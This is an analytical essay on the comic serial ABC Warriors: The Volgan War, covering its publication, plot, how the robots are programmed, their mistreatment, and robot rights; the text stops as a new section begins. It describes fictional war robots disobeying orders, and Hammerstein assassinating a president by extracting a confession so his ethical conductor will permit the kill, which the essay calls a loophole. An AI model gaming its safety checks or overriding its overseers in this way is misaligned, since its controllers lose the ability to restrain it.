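# ABC Warriors: The Volgan War and its war robots

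## The comic, its makers and its story

*ABC Warriors: The Volgan War* is a comic serial in four books about old robots who recall the war humans built them to fight. Pat Mills wrote it, Clint Langley drew it, and the British weekly *2000 AD* ran it from December 2006 to March 2010. "ABC" stands for atomic, bacterial and chemical, the kinds of weapon the robots can withstand. The story opens on Mars, centuries after the war ended, and the robots tell one another what they did in it as they travel.

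*2000 AD* is an anthology of science-fiction strips, most of them serials in short weekly episodes. Issues are called "progs", and readers cite stories by prog number. The first issue came out on 26 February 1977, according to SF Encyclopedia's *2000 AD*. Mills created the comic, was its first editor and has written for it ever since. His other work includes *Charley's War*, a strip about a young British soldier in the First World War.

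Hammerstein, the robots' leader, first appeared before the ABC Warriors did. Mills introduced him in *Ro-Busters*, a strip about a robot disaster squad that ran in *Starlord*, a sister comic to *2000 AD* launched in 1978. Hammerstein is an obsolete soldier with a hammer for a right hand, and his partner is Ro-Jaws, a foul-mouthed sewer robot. Mills told Williams (2014), in *ABC Warriors*, that he named the duo after Rodgers and Hammerstein, the writers of musicals. According to *Whippet's Snippets*, a page on the comics writer John Wagner's website, *Starlord* outsold *2000 AD*, but its publisher merged it into the older comic after 22 issues. *Ro-Busters* moved to *2000 AD* too. In that strip Hammerstein told his "war memoirs", the first account of how humans came to build robots to fight the Volgans, the eastern power that invades the West in several of Mills's stories.

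*ABC Warriors* followed in prog 119, dated 30 June 1979. It is set earlier, in the last days of the war, when an officer called Colonel Lash has Hammerstein recruit six other robots and then sends all seven to Mars, where rival corporations are fighting over resources. Hammerstein's years in the disaster squad therefore come after the war and the first Mars mission, although they were published first. Later series took the team thousands of years into the future and eventually back to Mars. When *The Volgan War* begins, they are trying to keep the peace there in a civil war among the human colonists.

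### Publication and editions

Mills had worked in the French comics industry, which sells long stories in yearly hardback "albums" of 64 or 80 pages, and he brought the format back to Britain. According to Thrillpowered Thursday (2012), a blog that rereads old issues of the weekly *2000 AD*, Mills writes an album-length story, the weekly splits it into ten or so episodes of about six pages, and the publisher, Rebellion, can then sell it as a book in Britain and on the Continent. Mills and Langley had already tried this with six 48-page episodes of *Sláine*, a Celtic fantasy strip.

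| Book | Progs | Weekly run | First hardback |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Prog 2007, then 1518–1525 | December 2006 to February 2007 | 2009 |
| II | 1550–1559 | August to October 2007 | 2010 |
| III | 1601–1606 and 1611–1616 | August to December 2008 | September 2010 |
| IV | 1666–1677 | January to March 2010 | July 2011 |

The Christmas special titled "Prog 2007" came out between progs 1517 and 1518. It carried a double-length opening episode, according to Treasury of British Comics' *A.B.C. Warriors » The Volgan War Book I*.

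The serial ran from 2007 to March 2010, though listings often give its dates as 2007–2009. 2000 AD's shop dates the first part of Book IV to 6 January 2010 and the eleventh to 17 March, with one more episode to come the following week. Two of the books ran in 2007 and none in 2009, so Thrillpowered Thursday's phrase "four annual stories" is slightly inaccurate.

Rebellion expanded the 72-page weekly stories into 96-page hardbacks, mostly by adding new artwork from Langley. The first was on sale by the end of October 2009, when Thrillpowered Thursday's *Spurrier's Scrap* (2009) described it as containing the episodes, some extra double-page spreads, an introduction and commentary by Mills, and a timeline meant to clear up points that had confused readers. The publisher's shop lists 2 March 2010 for this volume and July 2014 for the third and fourth, presumably the dates of later printings.

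In March 2018 Rebellion collected the first two volumes again in *The Mek Files 04*, a 208-page hardback, and left the other two for a later book in the same line. The whole story is also available in two 192-page hardbacks from Hachette. The first focuses on the war memories and the second on the rescue of a robot called Zippo.

### The war, and how the serial revises it

Earlier stories had left the war undated. *The Volgan War* sets it in 2082–84. The publisher's summary, 2000 AD's *ABC Warriors*, calls it "a vicious conflict fought for oil on Earth". In *Invasion!*, an older Mills strip, the Volgans overran Western Europe in 1999. The new serial keeps that invasion as history and counts it as the Third World War, so the robots fight in a later one.

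In the 1970s the Volgans were a thinly disguised Soviet Union. The Slings and Arrows' *ABC Warriors*, a review of the first volume, now describes them as a revived and renamed Eastern European empire, whose exact origin that volume does not disclose. Mills drew on the political and environmental worries of the decade in which he was writing and set much of the action in real places, including Moscow's Red Square and Vilnius. Robots do most of the fighting on both sides, with human generals commanding those on the Western side. The Volgans lose their human leader early, and Volkhan, a sadistic robot whose followers call him the Ikon, takes over. The Slings and Arrows' review of the second volume points out this contrast in leadership, which matters to how the comic treats obedience.

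*The Volgan War* contains several "retcons" (short for retroactive continuity), which are changes to facts established in earlier stories. The largest concerns Judge Dredd, the future policeman who is *2000 AD*'s best-known character. A 1995 Dredd strip, also by Mills, showed Hammerstein in a battle in Dredd's world in 2071, after both the Volgan War and the Mars mission. The war now takes place in 2082, so that order of events is impossible.

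The 1979 stories presented the seven ABC Warriors as one-off characters. *The Volgan War* also changes this, showing each of them for the first time among others of the same design, as one unit in a platoon of specialists. Hammerstein is a Mark III, the third model in a line of war robots.

Mills also expanded scenes he had already written. Mongrol, the strongest of the team, first appeared in 1979, with a few pages on how a girl called Lara secretly rebuilt him from wreckage. The new version covers the same events in three issues and keeps some of the original dialogue. Langley's Lara looks nothing like the girl in a nightdress drawn by the original artist, Mike McMahon. Details about a robot in one story may therefore not hold in another.

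### The storytellers

A journey across Mars frames the story. The team is travelling to Marineris City to offer a vacant place to Zippo, a robot its members believe they hardly know. On the way they tell war stories and discover that they all met him in the war. Hammerstein's memoir, the only account of the war in *Ro-Busters*, becomes one of several, including one from a robot who fought for the enemy.

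Hammerstein, Mongrol and Joe Pineapples narrate the first volume, and Hammerstein tells his story first. He is a dutiful, patriotic soldier whom Mills calls "the ultimate good guy robot". Mongrol commanded a paratroop platoon until a drop into Volgan territory destroyed all of his body except his head. Joe Pineapples is a sniper and assassin who is vain about his looks and close to Hammerstein.

Blackblood was a Volgan commander, expert in terror and interrogation, until the West captured him and altered his mind. He has kept betraying people since. Mills told Williams that the name comes from the oil in Blackblood's body, and the reference pictures he sent the original artist were mostly of work by H. R. Giger, the Swiss artist who designed the creature in *Alien*. Mills sent pictures of knights' helmets for Deadlock. Deadlock led the Knights Martial, an order of robots with psychic powers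 and the authority to execute war criminals from either side, and he follows a religion called Khaos.

Steelhorn, whose alloys were supposed to be indestructible, was the West's great hero of the war and now acts as the voice of Medusa, the mind of the planet Mars. Zippo comes last. He was a flamethrower robot in the special forces who reported to Colonel Lash. His purposes in the other robots' stories are hard to read, because he sometimes helps them but at other times seems to have quite different orders. He also habitually inscribed mottoes on his comrades, which The Slings and Arrows compares to tattooing.

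One of the seven, Mek-Quake, does not get a turn, and his place is now vacant. He is a demolition machine who has a tiny brain and enjoys cruelty.

### The four volumes

Volume one begins at Broadband Asylum, a mental hospital for robots on Mars, where the others commit Mek-Quake. He asks them to keep his place open, but they don't intend to, and only Hammerstein is bothered by this. On the road, Hammerstein describes a battle against giant robots that look like Stalin, and Mongrol tells of the failed parachute drop and of Lara, whom the Volgans killed for sheltering him. Joe tells of a mission to Moscow to assassinate Volkhan. He carries in a few innocent-looking parts inside his own body, kills a robot taxi driver for the rest, and uses the taxi's satellite navigation to guide the bullet. Volkhan survives the shot and turns out to be a patient at Broadband Asylum too.

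In volume two Volkhan tries to talk Mek-Quake into freeing him, and Mek-Quake refuses until Blackblood calls, "as a friend", to tell him that Zippo is getting his job. Meanwhile Blackblood cheerfully tells his companions that he murdered Lara's parents, and Mongrol answers that one of the two will leave the team after the mission. Deadlock's story explains why Volkhan is still alive. Deadlock had him at his mercy, judged that death or prison would make him a martyr, and instead operated on him to stop him ever building another robot "son". As the travellers reach the city, Mek-Quake kills the guards and lets Volkhan out.

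The third volume contains two long flashbacks. Steelhorn recalls how Volkhan and Blackblood infected him with a computer virus that made him kill civilians and allies until Zippo gave him the cure. After the war, his own army dropped him into a furnace. Zippo, now in a police cell and sentenced to death, recalls painting anti-government slogans as an outlaw in Marineris City and being captured by the G-Men, a special police unit. Blackblood then deserts and joins Volkhan, who is advancing on the city with a band of robots who each want revenge.

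Volume four stays mostly in the present. The team frees Zippo and takes him to his secret ally, the "Urban Fox", who turns out to be Ro-Jaws from the *Ro-Busters* days. Volkhan's approach sets off an uprising among the city's robots, and the Warriors force a truce on the G-Men so they can deal with Volkhan. The Warriors nearly lose because Blackblood has passed on each of their weaknesses. Volkhan's troops overrun the Red House, the seat of the Martian president, but Steelhorn then fetches his wartime weapon, the vortex hammer, from a museum and destroys them with it. Volkhan and Blackblood escape, leaving Mek-Quake to die. Mek-Quake ejects in time, becomes a celebrity and goes on a book tour. Zippo joins the team.

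Mills and Langley continued the story in *Return to Earth* (2012), *Return to Mars* (2013–14), *Return to Ro-Busters* (2016) and *Fallout* (2017–18).

### How Langley made the pictures

Langley had worked with Mills since 1994, when he painted *Dinosty*, a strip about royal dinosaurs, entirely by hand. Over the next decade he moved from paint towards what 2000 AD (2021) calls "computer-aided photo manipulation", and *The Volgan War* belongs to that later period. He combined traditional painting with photographic reference and finished the art digitally. The robots look like solid objects under real light, with rust, rivets and dirt.

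The method let Mills write crowd scenes. Each Warrior now had a platoon of doubles, and Langley filled ruined battlefields with hundreds of similar machines. He also drew a march-past of robots through Red Square, full-page portraits of each member of the team, and an asylum too contorted to build. He introduced the giant Stalins on a sideways double page, so the reader has to turn the comic to see them at full height. Mills's giant robots had been introduced the same way in prog 138 in 1979 and again in the 1980s.

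## How the robots are programmed and given a conscience

In Mills's stories, humans build three models of the Hammerstein war robot, and only the third is usable. The Mark I kills anyone, the Mark II refuses to fight, and the Mark III, the hero's own model, has values and emotions that should let it fight without slaughtering civilians. *The Volgan War* takes most of this history for granted. Mills told it, not always consistently, in Hammerstein's war memoirs in *Ro-Busters* (1978), in the 1988 *ABC Warriors* serial *The Black Hole*, and in *Savage*, a later strip about the resistance in occupied Britain.

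### The Mark I and the Mark II

In the war memoirs, the Mark I Hammerstein attacks anything that moves or has body heat, according to *Ro-Busters* (2013), part of Dredd Alert's episode-by-episode blog on the strips. In *Savage*, the model first sees combat in 2009 at Fishguard, Wales, more than seventy years before the events of *The Volgan War*. The robots kill civilians as well as Volgans when they operate on their own. When American soldiers control them remotely, the Volgans take over the controls and drive the Americans back across Wales. The American public protests, and thousands of Hammersteins are destroyed for fear that the Volgans will reprogram them.

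According to Warlord Games' background notes for a miniatures game based on *The Volgan War*, Howard Quartz, whose company made the robots, pushed ahead with them although they struggled to tell friend from foe. Quartz later lost 90% of his body in a terrorist incident involving a rogue Hammerstein and had himself rebuilt as a cyborg. In *Secret City*, a 2011 *Savage* story, the Volgans' first Blackblood robots behead and dismember their enemies but cannot tell friend from foe either.

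Mills has given three explanations of why the Mark II failed:

- In the war memoirs, whole platoons surrender to the Volgans.
- In *The Black Hole*, the designers give the robots "genuine moral values". The robots become pacifists, try to convert the human soldiers, and die for it.
- In *Savage*, the robots' ethical values include the price of collateral damage. They surrender because a battle would lower property values in Virginia Water, a wealthy suburb near London. The Americans have planned this failure to get rid of British resistance groups.

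The three accounts of the Mark II don't fit into a single history. In the war memoirs, the surrenders can be read as a plain malfunction. In *The Black Hole*, the Mark II does exactly what a moral robot might do, and the army has no use for it. The *Savage* version is more cynical, because its "ethical values" are a list that somebody writes, and the list can include house prices.

### How the Mark III came to feel

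The designers wanted the Mark III's artificial conscience to be a compromise, strong enough to stop the prototype, Hammerstein, from killing civilians but too weak to make him ask why he is fighting. In *The Black Hole*, they give him patriotism and the beliefs that the enemy is always evil and that war is necessary to protect the national interest. Fictional Characters Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, adds the belief that his commander is always right. These beliefs and the emotions that go with them make up his conscience.

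At first, Hammerstein's master program rejects the new values because they contradict one another, and at three months old he falls into a catatonic state. They conflict because human warfare permits "our side" to do things that are evil when the other side does them. A robot cannot consistently believe both that killing civilians is evil and that its commander is always right if the commander orders it to kill civilians.

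Hammerstein's programmer, Jodi Jones, takes him to a robopsychologist, and the two try to synchronize his programs by making him feel something. They expose him to novels, paintings, films and music, including the complete works of the romantic novelist Barbara Cartland. Nothing happens until he sees the pair kissing. His first genuine emotion is jealousy, and he kills them both without understanding why. According to Fictional Characters Wiki, Jodi's death is an accident. Hammerstein swings his hammer at the psychologist but hits her, then takes off the man's head. He later tries to screw it back on. In the war memoirs, a special spanner unscrews Hammerstein's own head, so perhaps he expected human heads to work the same way.

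The treatment is based on the fairly plausible idea that feelings such as loyalty and hatred let soldiers live with inconsistent rules. But the makers could not choose which feeling the treatment would produce. The one it produced led directly to the deaths of two unarmed people, which the conscience was meant to prevent. The army still used Hammerstein as the template for later Mark IIIs.

The war memoirs include none of this, and the Mark III simply has intelligence and feelings. The army tests the prototype, Hammerstein, by sending him to serve with human troops. He rescues the blinded Sergeant Kowalski, carries him, and fights beside him without admitting to being a robot. When Hammerstein records a Volgan offensive and must get the news to the American generals, Kowalski orders the robot to kill him first. According to Dredd Alert, Hammerstein obeys, and afterwards thinks he should have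 his brain checked because he "wasted 25 minutes burying the Sarge".

He does not think the shooting needs checking. He follows orders in what he does to Kowalski, and his feelings affect only the 25 minutes left over. Dredd Alert records that in a later episode he goes further by throwing himself in front of Brannigan, the youngest soldier in his unit, and a Volgan bayonet cuts his oil lines. According to Dredd Alert, the army replaces its human soldiers with robots after a battle with 85% American casualties.

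### What *The Volgan War* adds

*The Volgan War* gives Hammerstein other robots to care about. He is now a sergeant in charge of a unit of Hammersteins, and one of the few robots that the human generals do not move by remote control. The fan wiki TV Tropes treats this independence as peculiar to him as the prototype, since the other Hammersteins must obey their human officers. Warlord Games describes the Western robots as obeying every human command, even at the cost of their own survival, while the Volgan machines have autonomy. In Warlord's game, Hammerstein's "boys" are Mark I robots, although in *Savage* that model dates from 2009.

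According to Warlord Games, Hammerstein's brain was so sophisticated that he developed his own moral code and came to feel responsible for the robots under him. The values listed in *The Black Hole* don't include this responsibility. His makers wanted him to spare human civilians and believe in his country, but had no reason to make him value war robots that the army regarded as expendable.

### Three abilities that the stories run together

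The word "conscience" covers several different abilities in these stories. One is telling soldiers from civilians, which a robot with no values could do if its sensors and software were good enough. Another is obeying built-in values, which means acting on whatever rules or feelings somebody else installed. A third is judging whether an order or a war is right, and being able to conclude that it is not.

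The war memoirs treat telling targets apart and having a conscience almost as one thing, because giving a robot feelings is part of the fix for a machine that shoots at body heat. Yet a robot can care about civilians and still mistake one for a soldier. The Mark I cannot tell targets apart. The Mark II of *Savage* obeys its built-in values perfectly, with absurd results, while the Mark II of *The Black Hole* seems to judge the war and reject it. The designers of the Mark III want a robot that tells targets apart and obeys its values but never judges the war.

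On that last point they fail, at least partly. In *The Volgan War* Hammerstein disobeys orders to save his robots from the giant Stalins. He has no difficulty telling targets apart here, and his built-in values favour the order because he is programmed to believe that his commander is right, so his disobedience looks like real judgement. Warlord Games, however, states that he could not directly contradict an order. If so, he must have found some way round it. The comic's plot is better evidence than a game maker's summary, but in both versions he wants an outcome that his officers don't.

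Even so, he judges one order and goes on fighting the war. He also protects his own unit, but many soldiers take risks for their comrades without ever questioning a war. Dredd Alert's *The A.B.C. Warriors* (2014) describes how, in the first *ABC Warriors* episode, he puts a dying robot out of its misery, although the robot's pain then kills his lieutenant. This is also loyalty to a comrade, and he doesn't judge the war itself until the sequel.

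### The killing of President Quartz

*Return to Earth* is mostly a flashback to the time between the first Mars mission and *Ro-Busters*. *The Slings and Arrows* explains that the United States vetoes a United Nations plan to outlaw war and treat any leader who starts one as a criminal. A contact at the UN asks Hammerstein to kill the American president, Dick Quartz, so that the vote will go the other way. The president is the nephew of Howard Quartz, whose interests control the White House.

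Hammerstein fights his way past the Secret Service and a newer model, the Mark IV, and reaches the Oval Office. His "ethical conductor", software that assesses whether a person is a hostile target, stops him from killing President Quartz because it does not class him as one. Hammerstein therefore gets Quartz to admit to war crimes that the United States committed in the Volgan War. The conductor then classes Quartz as hostile, and Hammerstein kills him.

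The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. Hammerstein may kill a person only if the conductor counts that person as an enemy.
2. The conductor does not normally count the president of his own country as an enemy.
3. Someone responsible for war crimes is an enemy, whichever side he is on.
4. President Quartz admits responsibility for American war crimes.
5. Therefore Quartz is an enemy, and Hammerstein may kill him.

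Hammerstein's argument depends mostly on the claim that a war criminal is an enemy whichever side he is on. The Mark III is built to believe that the enemy is always evil, but this does not imply that anyone evil is the enemy. The designers would hardly have wanted that implication, because their own leaders could then count as enemies. Hammerstein has either reversed the belief or found that the conductor works by a different rule.

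There is a case for calling this conscience. Hammerstein holds his own president to the standard that the army applied only to Volgans, which removes the contradiction that had made him catatonic. Instead of smashing or ignoring the conductor, he gives it a relevant fact that is true within the story.

But he had accepted the mission before he heard the confession. He wants Quartz dead because of the vote, and he needs the crimes because the software won't permit the killing without them. A confession made to an armed robot is also poor evidence, and The Slings and Arrows remarks that several tons of machinery would be terrifying in anyone's office. Under the ordinary laws of war, past crimes don't make a man a hostile target, but they are a reason to arrest him and try him.

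On balance, the confession is a loophole, because the conductor checks only whether a person is an enemy, and Hammerstein has learned how to get a positive result. If he shows conscience in *Return to Earth*, he shows it earlier, when he decides that ending war is worth killing a president for. The conductor plays no part in that decision and cannot assess it.

He and the UN contact who sent him are responsible for the death. But the plan succeeds. The vote passes and single armed combat replaces war, so the contact, an African ambassador, later beats Great Britain in a trade negotiation by fighting.

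### The prime directive

Howard Quartz walks in after the killing and shows little grief for his nephew. Hammerstein tries to kill Quartz too but cannot. Quartz cheerfully explains that all his machines contain a prime directive against killing him. He had driven the production of the first war robots, so the moral case against him is at least as strong as the case against the president. But the prime directive protects him whatever he has done, unlike the ethical conductor, which responds to evidence about a person.

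This directive is the clearest case in the stories of a safety rule that serves only its author. It also shifts some of the blame for Hammerstein's failure to stop Howard Quartz onto Quartz himself, who took the choice away from him. In *Return to Mars* the Warriors learn that Quartz is supplying both sides of the Martian civil war and decide to execute "the father of all A.B.C. Warriors", as downthetubes' *Sneak Preview and Review* puts it. To get past the directive they need Ro-Jaws, an ill-mannered sewer robot and the only machine that has ever shown signs of being able to defy it.

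### Minds that others have altered

io9's *#9*, a short profile of the team, asks who is responsible for the robots and answers that it is the military brains of both sides. That works for their manufacture. It is less help when someone gets inside a robot's mind later on and changes it.

Weapons that turn robots against their own side go back to the 1979 strip, where a "scrambled egg" grenade scrambles their brains. *The Volgan War* has a more elaborate version, a virus created by Lara's father, the robot designer Mikhail Zhigunov. Volkhan and Blackblood plant it in Steelhorn while he sleeps, and it makes him believe that he is Kalevala, Volkhan's dead "son". Hammerstein loses his legs and several comrades in the slaughter that follows.

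Steelhorn is not to blame for the massacres. He did not choose the belief and had no chance to examine it, so the guilt belongs to Volkhan and Blackblood. The Western military commits a smaller wrong by covering up the killings. Steelhorn still flees in shame, as a driver might feel terrible about a death he caused through no fault of his own. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "agent-regret". His shame suggests that the virus left his moral feelings intact and changed only who he thought he was.

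In one account of Blackblood's origin, a Volgan scientist called Zakaroff sets out to build a robot capable of treachery. After repeated failures, he forces two lovers to torture each other and uses black magic to harness their betrayal. The method works, and Blackblood kills Zakaroff. Western surgeons later remove the worst of Blackblood's character, but according to The Slings and Arrows, a few circuits of his old Volgan programming are still active in *The Black Hole*. He betrays the team in that story and again in *The Volgan War*, when he deserts to Volkhan.

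Warlord Games writes that Blackblood's inherent treachery "would not be suppressed for long", but centuries pass between the surgery and his desertion. Zakaroff made him treacherous, and Colonel Lash recruited him because his skills were useful, so both share the blame. But nobody is controlling Blackblood when he telephones Mek-Quake or passes on his comrades' weaknesses, and he plans and enjoys these betrayals. He also belongs to the Church of Judas, where robots who have betrayed their masters pray to lose their guilt, so he apparently knows what guilt is. If Hammerstein deserves credit for outgrowing his programming, it is hard to excuse Blackblood entirely because of his.

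Deadlock's operation leaves Volkhan unable to build more "sons", but it doesn't change his cruel character. After he escapes, he gathers followers instead of building them. He remains fully responsible for the attack on Marineris City. Deadlock is also partly responsible, because he bet that removing this one ability would be enough.

In stories from before and after *The Volgan War*, owners deliberately remove a robot's conscience. In *Return to Mars*, the robot once called Happy Shrapnel has given up war, taken the name Tubal Caine and adopted a son. He refuses to kill Volkhan for Howard Quartz, so Mek-Quake, who now works for Quartz, tears off Caine's head and murders his son. The shock crashes Caine's system, as Quartz intended, and he restarts with his default personality, no longer a pacifist. In *The Gothic Empire* (1984–85), part of Mills's series *Nemesis the Warlock*, Hammerstein's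 own army catches him showing mercy to alien civilians. The Mark III's designers had wanted this behaviour, but he now serves a different army, which treats it as a fault, reprograms him and sends him on a suicide mission.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The ethical conductor resembles the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed for real military robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), after research funded by the US Army. The governor is software that checks a robot's decision to fire before it can use its weapons. It blocks lethal force by default and permits it only if the action breaks no prohibition drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and at least one explicit obligation requires it. Arkin argued that such a robot might behave better than frightened or angry soldiers.

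He also proposed a kind of artificial guilt, a number that rises when the robot causes more harm than it predicted. Once the number passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use its weapons. Unlike the feelings in *The Black Hole*, this guilt can only restrain the robot and could not make it jealous or fond of a sergeant.

Hammerstein's trick would be harder to play on the governor, because a confession would not by itself create an obligation to kill. But the governor, like the conductor, depends on accurate inputs. If the robot mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the governor will approve the killing even if it applies every rule correctly. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey raised this objection early on, arguing that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. Arkin also left it to humans to judge whether a war was just, as the Mark III's designers did.

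Arkin tested his governor in simulation, and no military has announced that it uses one in combat. Policy has focused instead on the people in charge. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the United Nations, a group of government experts had until 2026 to draft the elements of an international agreement, and its 2025 drafts also relied on human judgment and control.

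## How the robots are used, mistreated and denied rights

In Mills's stories, humans control nearly all of the Western army's robots and readily sacrifice them. According to Dredd Alert, the officers in the 1979 strip sit in underground bunkers about fifty miles behind the front and drink synthetic champagne. The generals in *The Volgan War* still steer most of the Hammersteins from a distance. Sergeant Hammerstein moves freely, but the generals decide where his unit goes and how many robots they are willing to lose.

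Robo-paratroopers such as Mongrol think and act for themselves but have a built-in commitment to duty, according to Warlord Games' *paratroopers never die they go to hell and regroup*, a background article for its miniatures game. The generals regard them as "intelligent bullets". That commitment probably makes obedience easier to get, since nobody has to steer a robot that wants to carry out its orders.

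The officers also risk robots to test them. In the second episode of 1979, Colonel Lash withdraws Hammerstein's tank support just as the Volgans reactivate a robot unit they had shut down for its brutality. Lash wants to know whether Hammerstein is good enough for the Mars mission.

### The pain barrier

The remote link lets an officer experience what a robot does, while a "pain barrier" keeps him from feeling the robot's pain. Hammerstein removes the barrier from a dying robot and kills it to end its suffering. The robot's pain passes to Hammerstein's superior officer, Lieutenant Rodney, and kills him.

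The killing comes from the first *ABC Warriors* episode, which appeared 27 years before *The Volgan War*. According to Dredd Alert, twenty of the rookie robots also die in that episode, fifteen of them from gas. Only Rodney gets a posthumous medal.

Rodney's death looks deliberate, because Hammerstein could presumably have finished off the robot with the barrier still in place, but nobody proves anything against him. This seems inconsistent with Mills's view of Hammerstein as the ultimate good guy.

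The scene is also the best evidence in these stories that the robots really suffer, because a man can feel the robot's pain and it is bad enough to kill him. The army must know about the pain, since somebody designed a device to protect the officers from it, though apparently nobody designed one for the robots.

### The drop at Zarnhem

"Zarnhem" is a nickname for a disastrous parachute drop over Vilnius, after Arnhem, the Dutch town where an Allied airborne assault failed in 1944. Mongrol leads his platoon into a Volgan ambush. According to Warlord Games, American intelligence had already discovered the ambush, but the commanders went ahead because they wanted a disaster that would maintain support for the war and keep the public afraid.

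Mongrol's main and reserve parachutes fail, and his head lies conscious among the wreckage for seven days. The only other survivor is Zippo, who has orders to kill any witnesses. Before Zippo can kill Mongrol, Volgan robots attack, and Zippo leads the fighting away, perhaps out of pity.

The generals have an inconsistent view of robots. They count the paratroopers as ammunition, but their plan works only if the public cares about losing them, or at least about losing the battle. They also send someone to silence the survivors, so they must think people might believe a robot's account.

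Mills seems to have added the officers' conspiracy in *The Volgan War*, turning an ordinary military disaster into a crime. Dredd Alert's entry on the 1979 version, *The ABC Warriors* (2014), describes Zarnhem as a Volgan settlement and gives no hint that anyone on Mongrol's side wanted the assault to fail.

### Mongrol and Lara

In the 1979 version, Lara is a "battle-comber" who scavenges battlefields with her aunt. The aunt hopes to sell Mongrol's head to the Volgans. Lara builds it a new body from the remains of other robots, but she cannot start its motor. The Volgan secret police find Mongrol helpless and torture him on an "electro-rak", and the current starts the motor. He kills them, discovers that they have killed Lara and her aunt, and buries Lara.

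In *The Volgan War*, Lara is the daughter of robot designers who secretly oppose the regime, and Volkhan himself carries out the torture. Accounts differ on who kills Lara. Warlord Games names Blackblood, but Blackblood tells his companions that he murdered her parents and that partisans stopped him from killing her.

Mongrol's own side treats him no better. In 1979 a soldier shouts that the "metal freak" is too dangerous to live, and the Allies try to destroy him. When military police capture him, he wrecks their vehicle but lets them run away. Although grief and torture have left him able to say little except "Mongrol smush!", he can evidently still choose to spare people.

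He later tries to be good because Deadlock told him that only good robots go to heaven, where he hopes to see Lara again. In *The Black Hole*, Blackblood tells him that robots just go to the smelter.

### Steelhorn and the furnace

Blackblood is right about what the army does with its robots. In prog 127, from August 1979, Steelhorn kills the Volgan leader and ends the war after ten years of fighting, according to Dredd Alert. (Mills later dated the war to 2082–84, which contradicts this length.) Steelhorn then becomes a pacifist, and Hammerstein attacks him in a failed attempt to make him fight again. Steelhorn expects to leave the army and become a fireman, but the army drops him into a fusion furnace. It also melts down other robots who expected to start new lives. Steelhorn survives as a pool of living metal called "the Mess", which flows out and kills the furnace operator.

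Volume three retells this but sets it after a virus has made Steelhorn commit massacres. He goes to the demobilisation camp horrified by what he has done, so a job saving lives would mean more to him than it did in the 1979 version. The Slings and Arrows praises Mills for bringing "logic and sense" to a story he had originally put together hastily.

The army had promised to reprogram its robots for civilian life. This was a strange reward for winning a war, because it meant altering the robots' minds, but Steelhorn wanted it. The promise also helped the army, since robots who believed it would report to the camp without a fight.

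In *Return to Earth*, Hammerstein goes to a recycling compound where robots are being melted down, to warn the robots there. They don't believe him at first, but then they fight their way out. He hides from the FBI by posing as one of the figures on a war memorial. The other figures are real war robots, and they come back to life and sacrifice themselves so he can escape.

The danger war robots pose in peacetime is a reason to disarm them or keep them under guard rather than destroy them. The army could argue that they are too dangerous to have around at all, and Mongrol's rampage and the Mess lend some support to this. So does *The Third Element* (2001), in which a rebuilt Steelhorn leads an attack that kills almost everyone in a Martian city. But Steelhorn had already given up fighting when he reached the camp, and his hatred of humans began in the furnace.

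### The Warriors betray Mek-Quake

The Warriors treat one of their own similarly when they let Mek-Quake hope to return from the asylum. Excluding him is reasonable, since his worsening mind had put the team in danger and they are sending him for treatment, but it isn't reasonable to mislead him about it.

The deception also gives Blackblood the secret that leads to Volkhan's release, and the asylum makes the escape easier by having Mek-Quake clean Volkhan's cell. Blackblood deserves most of the blame because he makes the telephone call on purpose. But Hammerstein doesn't act on his misgivings, even though he knows the army's assurances to old robots were worthless.

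### Zippo and the robots of Marineris City

Centuries after the war, humans on Mars still don't treat robots as citizens. Rioters in Marineris City have killed friends of Zippo. A tagger called Kroll teaches him graffiti, and besides painting slogans he sometimes attacks the police, hoping to provoke an uprising. The G-Men kill Kroll when they capture Zippo, who then holds out under interrogation. According to 2000 AD's shop, he is to be executed by being melted down, the fate the army chose for Steelhorn.

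The campaign is only partly Zippo's own. He learns that Medusa, the mind of the planet, has been manipulating Kroll because she wants to punish the humans for building the city. Zippo's ally Ro-Jaws had faced something similar in *Ro-Busters*, when he uncovered a robot revolt that humans were secretly directing and said he would have joined if robots had been running it. By that standard Zippo's graffiti is suspect, but the riots are a real grievance no matter who encouraged the slogans.

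The uprising finally comes when Volkhan advances on the city. He took no orders from humans in the war, which might make him look like the uprising's natural leader, but according to Warlord Games he also executed captured ABC Warriors on his anvil to inspire his troops. On Mars, he and his followers destroy everything on the way to the city.

Zippo and Volkhan both use violence, but Zippo attacks the police and the government that employs them, on behalf of robots who live under both, while Volkhan kills civilians who have done nothing to him. Volkhan has no evident plan for the city's robots apart from using the disorder, and if he had won, they would probably have had a new master rather than freedom.

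The Martian government repeats what the army did after the war. President Diaz orders the G-Men to execute the Warriors once they have defeated Volkhan. The G-Men attack as soon as the battle is over, and Zippo leads the counterattack that drives them back to their headquarters. Robots could still lose the benefits of this military victory if the law continued to treat them as property.

Mills makes it very easy to side with Zippo. Diaz has even brainwashed Joe's former lover into sleeping with him. A decent official with good reasons to fear armed robots would have been harder to side against. The Slings and Arrows remarks that Mills's stories often set oppression against freedom and leave no doubt about which side he is on.

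### The case for robot rights

The argument that these events imply goes roughly like this:

1. The robots suffer, since their pain can kill a human who feels it.
2. They form loyalties and make plans, as Mongrol does with Lara and Steelhorn does when he decides to become a fireman.
3. Humans promised them a life after the war.
4. It is wrong to destroy someone who can suffer and has plans merely because he is no longer useful, and worse to do it after promising him a future.
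5. Therefore the army wronged its robots, and they should have rights that protect them from such treatment.

The promise is a limited basis for robots' rights because it covers demobilised soldiers but not the robots of Marineris City, many of whom presumably never fought in the war. It also matters only if a robot can be wronged. A man who promises his car a new engine and then scraps the car has broken no obligation to it. The case for rights therefore has to rest mostly on the robots' suffering and loyalty.

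It doesn't seem to matter much that humans installed the robots' loyalty and feelings. People don't choose their capacity for pain either, and it hurts just as much. Programming is an especially weak reason to disregard Hammerstein's feelings, because the army gave the Mark III emotions so that he would spare civilians. It can't reasonably rely on those emotions in battle and then dismiss them as mere programming when the war is over.

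Even if all this is right, it supports some rights better than others. Suffering is a strong reason not to torture a robot or melt it down alive, but it doesn't settle whether a robot should be able to vote, refuse an order or carry a flamethrower in a city. The most urgent right in these stories is not to be somebody's disposable property. In *Ro-Busters*, the owner of the rescue squad plots to kill all his robots for the insurance money, and their best hope is to escape to Saturn Six, a moon that robots have taken over.

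### Human soldiers in metal

A sceptic could object that Mills is really writing about human soldiers and has given them metal bodies.

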